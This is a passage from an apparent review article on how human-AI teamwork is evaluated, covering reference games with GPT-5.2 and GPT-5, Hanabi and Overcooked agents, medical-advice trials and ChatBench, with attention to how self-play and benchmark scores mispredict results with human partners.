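The matcher saw 12 target baskets and six others (four according to the paper's text, but its picture shows six and its prompts list 18 candidates). Participants knew their partner would be either a person or an AI, but not which. GPT-5.2 received the same task instructions as people, plus advice on communication, such as keeping messages short and changing a description its partner didn't understand. It could also see the earlier messages.

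Based on the first round alone, GPT-5.2 would rank above people, whether it played with a copy of itself or with a human matcher.

The next table compares four evaluations with GPT-5.2 as director. The last AI figure is an estimate that assumes a steady loss of 15.3 points per round.

| Evaluation | With GPT-5.2 as director | Pairs of people | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| self-play, round 1 | 92% | 80% | AI by 12 points |
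| human matcher, round 1 | 85% | 80% | AI by 5 points |
| self-play, round 4 | 77% | over 90% | people by at least 13 points |
| human matcher, round 4 | about 40% | over 90% | people by at least 50 points |

Revealing the problem required both a live partner and a long enough task. Self-play over four rounds would have given the right order but greatly understated how far the AI pairs with human matchers fell behind.

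The transcripts suggest several reasons for the decline. Besides losing its place in the sequence, the AI director sometimes described the wrong basket or added new details to descriptions that had worked before. In one game, a matcher placed a difficult basket correctly in the first two rounds, after much discussion. In the third round, the director described a different basket in its place. In the fourth, it described one from earlier in the sequence. When the matcher pointed this out, the director told them to move that basket to the current position.

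### How much work each pair had to do

As in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, human pairs used fewer words as they went on, with their total falling by about 75 words per round. One human pair called a basket the "scary rodent" by the third round, and another referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". AI pairs used 1,355 words in the first round, about three times as many as human pairs, and 1,384 in the fourth.

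AI matchers often repeated the director's whole description when they placed a basket, where a person would type "done" or "got it". Reading the repetition takes a human partner more time and effort than it takes an AI partner.

How an AI partner hurt communication depended on its role. With an AI director and a human matcher, pairs used about twice as many words as two humans did in the first round, and accuracy fell sharply in later rounds. With a human director and an AI matcher, accuracy was the lowest of the four combinations in the first round but changed little afterwards. These pairs also used the most words and turns in every round. In one game, the human director adopted the AI matcher's phrase "little feet" for a basket, but the matcher kept bringing up other details, such as the basket's red eyes, even in the fourth round.

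The difference between the roles makes sense because the director sets the order and decides what to say about each basket. If an AI director loses its place, a human matcher may be unable to tell which basket should come next. A human director can rephrase a description or add detail when an AI matcher has trouble with it, which takes more work but gives the pair a better chance of staying accurate.

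Ratings in the final survey reflected these difficulties. On a five-point scale, people gave human partners average scores of 4.25 to 4.88 for qualities such as capability and adaptability, and gave AI partners 2.12 to 3.18. The lowest score came from human matchers rating how much their collaboration with an AI director had improved over time. Participants also rated how human their partner seemed from 0 to 100, giving people an average of 77 and GPT-5.2 an average of 13. Some may therefore have tried less hard once they suspected their partner was an AI, and matchers whose clarifying questions didn't help sometimes appeared to give up.

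### What switching off reasoning may have changed

Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting at "none" because longer thinking would have slowed the conversation. The prompt still required it to write a short analysis before each message, including which baskets its partner might confuse. The results may not apply as well to models with reasoning switched on, which many people use.

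The researchers also tried three higher reasoning settings in games between copies of GPT-5.2. They ran each follow-up condition at most twice.

| Reasoning setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (18 pairs) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| low | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| high | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

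Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy did not rise steadily with reasoning on, and they see no evidence that the pairs built common ground. But a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. More notably, the steady decline disappeared. Averaged over the three settings, accuracy was 94% in both the first and the last round. This is too little data to show that reasoning solves the problem, but it is a good reason not to assume the decline would occur with reasoning on.

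Reasoning did not make the pairs concise. They still used more than 1,100 words in every round at all three settings. No human participants played with a reasoning version, so we don't know whether it would have been as accurate with people or whether they would have tolerated the wait.

The groups were also small, and the task used only baskets and only English. Most of the human pairs came from a batch restricted to people with a perfect approval record on the recruitment site, and 32 of the 53 pairs the researchers sought provided usable data. Less careful pairs might not have reached 90%. This selection doesn't explain why accuracy fell so sharply with an AI director, since the researchers screened those participants as well.

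### Tangrams with alternating roles

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 109 students each played 50 rounds with a person or GPT-5, and copies of GPT-5 also played each other. In each round, the director described one marked tangram out of ten, and the matcher, who could not ask questions, chose one. Each tangram came up once in every block of ten rounds. Nobody told the students whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

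| Pair | Accuracy, block 1 | Accuracy, block 5 | Words per description, block 1 | Words per description, block 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 | 56 |
| a person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

All three kinds of pair improved significantly. The mixed pairs gained slightly more accuracy than the human pairs, but they started so much lower that they were still far behind at the end. The AI pairs started at almost the same accuracy as the mixed pairs, then jumped to 86% in the second block. Two copies of GPT-5 could evidently learn from their first attempts in a way that a person and GPT-5 could not.

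In this experiment, a short self-play test would have misled in the opposite direction from the basket task. GPT-5 would have looked much worse than people after one block but better than them after four. Neither result would have shown that mixed pairs would finish more than 20 points behind human pairs.

A language model sorted the descriptions by style and classed 68% of those in human pairs as analogies, but only 5% of those in AI pairs. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, perhaps because they were adapting to its style or trying to prevent mistakes.

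A director normally has good reason to reuse a description that worked. To test whether directors do this, Jones and colleagues measured how many words successive descriptions of the same figure had in common. Human directors reused more words after a success than after a failure, whatever their partner. GPT-5 did the same with another copy of itself, but with people the difference was not significant. The pattern was similar in the basket transcripts. When two copies of GPT-5.2 were paired, at least 60% of the words in a description came from the previous round's description, but with a human matcher this share dropped sharply in the third and fourth rounds.

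### Making the AI sound more human

If the problem was mainly style, a different prompt might fix it. For a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They refined this prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled human ones. A description could start as "leaping dancer" with details of the head, arms and legs, and later shrink to just "leaping dancer". With this prompt, AI pairs were highly accurate, consistent and brief.

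The researchers then compared 39 sessions with the new prompt, 39 with the original and 32 between people. The new prompt changed GPT-5's style. About half of the descriptions were now analogies, and messages in mixed pairs were not longer than those in human pairs. GPT-5 also began to reuse more of its words after a success.

With the new prompt, mixed pairs were only slightly more accurate than with the original (p = 0.04). They remained far less accurate than human pairs and still reused fewer words from one block to the next. The researchers had developed the prompt in self-play, where it worked, but most of the benefit did not carry over when the partner was human.

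The experiment also helps answer whether people do worse simply because they know their partner is an AI, which the basket study leaves open. The new prompt raised the share of players who thought GPT-5 was human from 12% to 59%. Among players with a human partner, 84% thought their partner was human. If suspicion were the main problem, the new prompt should have closed much more of the gap in accuracy.

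Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures as well as talking about them. Two copies of GPT-5 interpret a tangram the same way because they are the same model. A person who reads "leaping dancer" may think of a different figure. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A direct test could have people and GPT-5 rate how well the same descriptions fit each figure, without any conversation.

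### Why the AI pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

In both studies, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs over repeated rounds, and the AI used far more words than people unless the researchers pushed it to be brief. The results differ for pairs made up of two copies of the same model, which several differences in design could explain.

| | Baskets | Tangrams |
| --- | --- | --- |
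| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Director | the same partner throughout | partners alternate |
| Conversation | as many messages as they like | one description, then a choice |
| Target | next basket in a sequence of 12 | one marked figure |
| Feedback | after each round of 12 | after each figure |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |

Reasoning is a strong candidate explanation, because the decline in the basket task disappeared in the few games with reasoning switched on. Another is that the basket task required the model to keep track of a sequence, while the tangram program marked the target every time. The two may be connected, since a model that reasons before each message has more opportunity to check which basket comes next.

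The more frequent feedback in the tangram game probably mattered too, because players could correct a misunderstanding before the same figure came up again. The basket players could correct each other during a round, but only if somebody noticed the mistake.

The AI pairs' starting accuracy also differed greatly between baskets and tangrams. Baskets have visible handles, colours and patterns, so a long literal description identifies most of them at the first attempt. The AI pairs could get 92% right without any conventions, which left their accuracy more room to fall than to rise. Tangrams are harder to describe literally, so the AI pairs had much more to learn.

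AI pairs don't always improve when they repeat a tangram task. *TRACE* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs' scores rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. AI pairs did not form comparable conventions with any of the five models tested, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A more capable model may partly explain the later success. Zeng and colleagues also found in early trials that GPT-4o could not cope with four rounds of the basket task.

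The alternating roles are less likely to explain why the AI pairs improved, because a copy of GPT-5 learns little about its partner's style by taking a turn as matcher. They could have helped the mixed pairs, since each partner regularly saw how the other described the figures, but those pairs still lagged behind. The published averages combine both roles, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was a worse director or a worse matcher.

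Training may help human-AI pairs more than prompting does. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vaduguru and colleagues in which vision-language models formed no conventions at first, but began forming them with human listeners after training that rewarded both success and brevity. The AI was always the speaker in that study, the role in which GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy with people.

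## Team scores and players' ratings in Hanabi and Overcooked

People and AIs can also work together without writing to each other. In Hanabi, partners can give each other only a few permitted hints, and in some video games they can only watch each other move. Every pair gets a score, so partners are easy to compare. However, people sometimes dislike a partner they score well with, and a pair can score well without cooperating much.

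### Agents that expect a partner like themselves

In Overcooked, two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They can't talk, so each has to use the other's movements to predict what they'll do next.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for five kitchen layouts. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, some with a population of other agents, and others with a simple model that imitated recorded human games. The researchers had only about 16 usable games between people per layout, and they used half of this data to build the model and the other half to build a human proxy for testing.

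The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the human proxy. The agents that had practised with the human model did much better with the proxy, although the model and the proxy had learned from different games.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model again scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

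The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapted. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents usually acted as if both chefs would go round in the same direction. They kept colliding with a person coming from the opposite direction until the person gave way. In a cramped kitchen, they always carried the soup out by the same route, even if somebody was standing there, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy couldn't learn during a game, so tests with it exaggerated how badly these agents would do with people. But because the team score is shared, it gives the agent equal credit for the person's adapting.

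### Other-Play with 20 board-game players

In Hanabi, the corresponding problem is that agents learn private codes. Other-Play makes these codes hard to learn by randomly renaming the card colours for each agent separately during training. A code such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working, because the two agents may use "red" for different colours.

Hu and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent could benefit from easier cards.

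People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two (p = 0.004). For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live.

The Other-Play agent outscored the self-play agent by 6.6 points with people, but tests with AI partners had shown a much smaller difference. In self-play, the self-play agent scored 23.99 and Other-Play agents of the same type averaged 24.06. In cross-play, the scores were 20.99 and 22.07, a lead of about one point for Other-Play.

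The human averages also depend on how a game is scored after a pair loses its third life. Hu and colleagues let the pair keep its points, whereas the standard rules reduce the score to zero. Pairs lost all their lives in 9 of 20 games with Other-Play and 17 of 20 with the self-play agent. Under the standard rules, the self-play agent would have averaged no more than 3.75, even with perfect scores in the other three games.

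### Similar scores, different ratings

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared Other-Play, a learned agent, with SmartBot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. At the time, Other-Play was the strongest learned Hanabi agent in cross-play, and SmartBot was the strongest rule-based one in self-play. Siu, Peña and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because it had been designed for unfamiliar partners.

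After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each of the two agents. The researchers varied which agent came first and didn't tell players which one they were playing with. After every game, players rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the agents on eight questions.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but with only 87 games for each agent and unmatched decks, the agents may still have differed in quality. Of the five players whose totals differed most between the agents, four did better with Other-Play.

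The ratings were much clearer. Players preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and found it more reliable. They also thought it played Hanabi better and understood the game better. Only mental workload showed no significant difference, and some players found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up working with it. One said of the agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

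Even the three players who reached 24 points with Other-Play in at least one game gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 out of 75 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experienced players rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose actions they can't interpret. Human players also usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards, while Other-Play is designed for a partner trained to manage without any agreement.

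### Deciding which measure counts

The Hanabi score measures how many cards the pair placed, so it also depends on luck with the deck and any extra effort the person made to cope with the agent. The ratings measure what playing with the agent was like, including whether the person could understand and trust it. They may better predict whether someone would choose the agent again, which matters if people are free to stop using it.

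Ratings are a poor substitute for the score, though. In Siu and colleagues' study, players' agreement that the team was playing well correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with it. Players also judged SmartBot the better player, although the scores did not clearly support this.

If researchers choose the deciding measure after seeing the data, they can probably find one that favours the agent they hoped would win. Siu and colleagues collected 21 measures: a score, 12 ratings and eight comparisons. If two agents were equally good on every measure, and the measures were independent with a 5% chance of a false positive each, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. Real ratings are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. A statistical correction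 reduces this problem, and Siu and colleagues applied one to the eight comparisons.

A correction can't settle which measure to use when two disagree for good reason. In the 2021 study, the agents tied on score, but players strongly preferred SmartBot. Which measure to use depends on what the agent is for. For a rescue team, researchers should probably judge by the outcome and require a minimum level of trust. For a game companion, they might judge by preference, as long as the score is acceptable. They can make this choice before the first game, when nobody knows which agent it will favour.

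They should also fix the wording of the question. In *CooT* (2025), an Overcooked study, each person played with seven agents per layout and ranked them "according to their performance". Siu and colleagues asked people which agent they preferred playing with. The player who scored 70 with Other-Play might have answered these two questions differently.

### What predicts a preferred Hanabi partner

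The same group later ran a much larger experiment to find out which properties of an agent predict people's preferences. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play with eight agents. The correlation between team score and players' ratings was 0.35, but it fell to 0.20 when they excluded an agent that played at random. Much of the correlation therefore came from people scoring badly with the random agent and disliking it. Among the other agents, score explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20² = 0.04).

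Some measures that need no human players predicted preferences better than the score did, including the variety of an agent's actions and how well it played with other AIs. This is useful for choosing which agents to test with people, but a correlation based on eight agents could easily change with different agents.

The 2025 results also limit what one can conclude from the earlier study. Players rated agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which starts from the literal meaning of hints, among the best, so people don't simply prefer hand-written rules. They also rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly this time, possibly because the mix of players was different. The novices in 2021 had also rated the two about equally.

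Learned agents had also become better at scoring with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), players of varying skill scored higher with agents trained on human games than with human experts who had each played more than 500 hours. The experts were at some disadvantage because many advanced players mostly play with people they know.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two standard questionnaires for players, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on the feeling of being a team. In one of its three studies, 94 students played two games each with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Scores on both questionnaires differed between partners of different quality. The students didn't know whether a partner was human while they played, but they found out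 before giving their ratings, so their general opinion of AI may have affected the ratings.

### Better scores in a harder kitchen

Overcooked remains a common test. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses Carroll and colleagues' five layouts and reports scores with other AIs separately from scores with human proxies. Most newer methods train the agent with a wide variety of simulated partners, in the hope that some will resemble the people it later plays with.

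*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, a method that searches for the partners an agent most needs to practise with. These are partners that score much higher with a copy of themselves than with the agent. If a partner scores 100 points with its copy and 40 with the agent, the difference of 60 shows that the agent has something to learn. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with either, so the difference is zero and the search does not favour it. The partners come from a model of cooperative play that stays fixed during the search, which prevents them from learning to sabotage the agent.

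Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT live with 40 people recruited online. Each played six rounds, with GOAT and five agents trained by other methods, in random order. The researchers used two of the more complex layouts. In Counter Circuit, a long counter separates the two sides of the kitchen, and players can save time by passing onions across it. Multi-Strategy Counter adds tomatoes, so the players also have to agree on a recipe.

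In tests with a human proxy, GOAT scored clearly higher than GAMMA, the previous best method, in both Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. With human partners, GOAT scored 38% higher in Multi-Strategy Counter but not significantly higher in Counter Circuit (p = 0.349).

The strength of the evidence for the 38% gain is unclear. Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ for it, and one of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for another comparison in the same layout. Forty people playing six rounds each could hardly produce such values unless the analysis treated many related measurements as independent. The gain may well be real, but the p-values shouldn't add much confidence in it.

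The players' ratings changed less than the scores. In the harder layout, people rated GOAT as more adaptable than the other agents but about as frustrating.

Chaudhary and colleagues think the best methods were equal in Counter Circuit because they were all close to the highest possible score. A study of how partners work together in the same layout casts some doubt on this explanation.

### Who does the work?

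In Counter Circuit, one player can complete a soup alone while the other does nothing. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often partners relied on each other. They looked for pairs of actions in which one player created a condition the other needed, such as putting an onion on the counter for the other to pick up. A handover counted as constructive if the object ended up contributing to the goal and the players weren't just passing it back and forth.

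After a pilot with five people, 31 students played with four agents, all trained with varied populations of partners. They played in Counter Circuit and in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone. The table shows the average points and the number of constructive handovers per soup. The handover figure is calculated from the published averages, at 20 points per soup.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Counter Circuit: handovers per soup | Forced Coordination: points | Forced Coordination: handovers per soup |
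| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLE | 76.2 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 4.0 |

In Counter Circuit, the pairs with the highest scores did not cooperate more on each soup. People often tried to start a handover, but the agents failed to act on 70% to 98% of these attempts, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. Chaudhary and colleagues believed that MEP was among the methods scoring near the maximum in Counter Circuit. In this study, the best human partner scored 80 points with MEP and 120 with COLE. The two research teams may have trained MEP differently, but its low score suggests there was room for improvement.

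Biswas and colleagues found that points correlated with constructive handovers at 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation only where cooperation is necessary. But the first correlation largely follows from arithmetic. A soup needs three onions and a dish, so if one player has to pass all of these to the other, each soup takes four handovers, which almost exactly matches the table. A pair that delivers more soups must then make more handovers, however clumsily they work together.

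The handover count alone also isn't enough to answer the question in the paper's title. There are no handovers when two chefs make three soups each without helping one another, or when one makes six while the other stands still, and the score is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a separate count of what each player did.

Few handovers would not be a problem if working separately were the better plan, so Biswas and colleagues tested whether the agents could cooperate when their partner depended on it. They paired the agents with a program that always put onions on the counter for the other player. Over 50 runs, FCP and HSP earned no points. COLE averaged 36 points and 0.6 constructive handovers; it would have made 4.4 handovers if it had followed the shared plan. These agents apparently failed to recognise an obvious offer of help.

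In Counter Circuit, scores with the human proxy would have been a poor guide to which agent played best with people. HSP scored 160 points with the proxy and COLE scored 100, but with people HSP averaged 41 and COLE averaged 76.

Biswas and colleagues also added a training reward for constructive handovers to three of the methods. The agents made more of these handovers without losing points, but the researchers report only training results for this change. Whether people would score higher with these agents or enjoy playing with them more remains untested.

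## Evidence from practical tasks and from public use

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both partners know the goal and a program keeps the score. When someone asks a chatbot about a headache, the chatbot has only what the person types, and usually nobody checks whether the advice helped. Researchers can score such conversations by choosing a problem whose right answer they know and having people describe it to a chatbot in their own words.

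### A randomised trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold, and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

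Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and could send it as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same two questions.

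| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| people with one of these models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group did as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action and better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was no more than about 48%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

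The results for conditions may exaggerate how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so a longer list was more likely to be correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about actions is a fairer comparison because it had one right answer out of five. On that question, people with GPT-4o did at least 20 percentage points worse than GPT-4o alone, and people with Command R+ did at least 11 points worse than Command R+ alone. With Llama 3, the difference was not significant.

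### How the right answer got lost

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. These rates were 18 to 32 points lower than when the models worked alone. The success rate for participants' final answers was at least another 31 points lower for every model. People therefore often failed to use a correct suggestion.

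Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why the models missed conditions they could identify alone. In 16, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never added more symptoms. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a participant who asked about severe stomach pains but left out where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones.

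The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two others focused too narrowly on a single phrase that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

In one example, two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room. The other wrote that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency department.

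Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, since the messages were so similar. But only the second message said that the headache had started suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked the first person about that, but GPT-4o's reply contained no question. So the failure is partly one of communication, and a test that supplies the whole scenario at once can't detect it.

Participants also had trouble judging the suggestions they received. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

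The models' results without users were also a poor guide to which one would be most useful. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users named the fewest correct conditions on average. The differences in the conversations are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't establish a new ranking.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

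Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They picked 236 questions that mentioned the relevant conditions and compared each model's score on the topic of a scenario with how well people did using that model for the scenario.

The exam scores were higher than people's success rate at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. More importantly, they were poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some topics had very few questions (only six for tinnitus), which would weaken any correlation, but gaps this large are hard to explain that way.

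The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients did clearly better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%.

The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than those of real participants. For 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real participants may have varied more because they noticed different symptoms and described them differently.

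The simulated patients' results also only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real participants did so only 2 to 3 points more often on average. The two groups' success at naming conditions showed no relationship across scenarios. Each estimate is based on ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

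### Later models and other users

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and none of its models is current. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the version of GPT-4o in the study and that newer models answer health questions much better. The Star reports that, according to OpenAI's figures, the newer models are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This addresses a weakness in the transcripts, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions with the newer models.

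In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the trial's researchers reply that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. But no one appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and members of the public, and the studies of newer systems have mostly used written cases.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 30 scenarios, each in two versions. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of the test's clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that people could manage at home.

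*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) questions how much measured rates of triage failure reveal about the models. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models with exam-style prompts and with messages written as a patient might write them, and the results depended on the format. But the patient-style messages came from researchers who knew what was wrong with the patient, so the study can't show what a patient would leave out.

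Google has tested newer systems with live users, using different measures of success. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Webster, Virmani and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers. In a blinded, randomised study, people with their own health questions rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. In the team's interviews and other studies, participants valued clarifying questions even when it took several turns to get an answer.

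*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's, and the agents' users more often said they felt prepared. Feeling prepared is a reasonable goal for this product, but it isn't the same as choosing the right action. The Hanabi studies found that people's ratings can differ considerably from their results.

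In another Google study, 98 patients at a clinic in Boston described their symptoms to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* (Hits Radio) reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that they corrected or supplemented up to six. The patients had real symptoms, which addresses a common criticism of Bean and colleagues' trial. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether patients were better off with the chatbot.

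Other trials show that people can benefit greatly from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on cases of joint and autoimmune disease. Those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

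Medical students know which symptoms to report and are better at judging suggestions. The cases were also more unusual than those in Bean and colleagues' study, which covered conditions that many participants would already have known or could easily have looked up. Either difference could explain why the model helped so much more.

Medical training can't be the whole explanation, because novices gained a lot from language models on biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, which gave them far more time to explore what the models could do. Even so, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

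### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Medicine might be a special case, since patients rarely know which facts matter. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) looked for the same loss using 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgement. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark that AI companies have long used to advertise their models. People recruited online answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b.

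Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to put it into their own words. Some answered each question themselves before consulting the chatbot, and others went straight to it. The table shows accuracy for those who went straight to the chatbot, alongside the accuracy of people and models working alone.

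| Subject | Person alone | Person with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | Person alone | Person with Llama | Llama alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 99% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| high school maths | 41% | 70% | 85% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
| college maths | 28% | 52% | 73% | 40% | 46% | 41% |
| physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 46% | 67% | 62% |
| moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% | 79% | 72% | 49% |

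The two columns for people alone differ because different participants used the two models. GPT-4o did better alone than with a person in four of the five subjects. Llama did about as well either way, except on the moral scenarios, where people working with it were much more accurate than Llama alone.

Tests without people ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the difference between them. Averaged over the subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by about 25 points when the models answered alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A 5-point lead might not justify paying for a large model instead of a cheap one that runs on a phone.

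Some of the disagreement came from the benchmark's answer format. For the scores in the table, the models answered in their own words, and another program extracted their choice. Many leaderboards instead require a single letter, which leaves the model no room to work through the problem. On high school maths, GPT-4o scored 49% in that format and 85% when it answered in its own words. Single-letter scores differed from the accuracy of people with a chatbot by 21 percentage points on average. Free answers, a more realistic test that still involves no people, reduced that difference to 10 points.

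The model's accuracy on a question poorly predicted people's accuracy when they used the model, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if people had received the same answers that the model gave on the benchmark.

Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person repeating the question almost exactly, getting an answer and submitting it. If the question asks which of four numbers does not round to 500, a person who only asks how rounding works may get a perfect explanation and still choose the wrong number.

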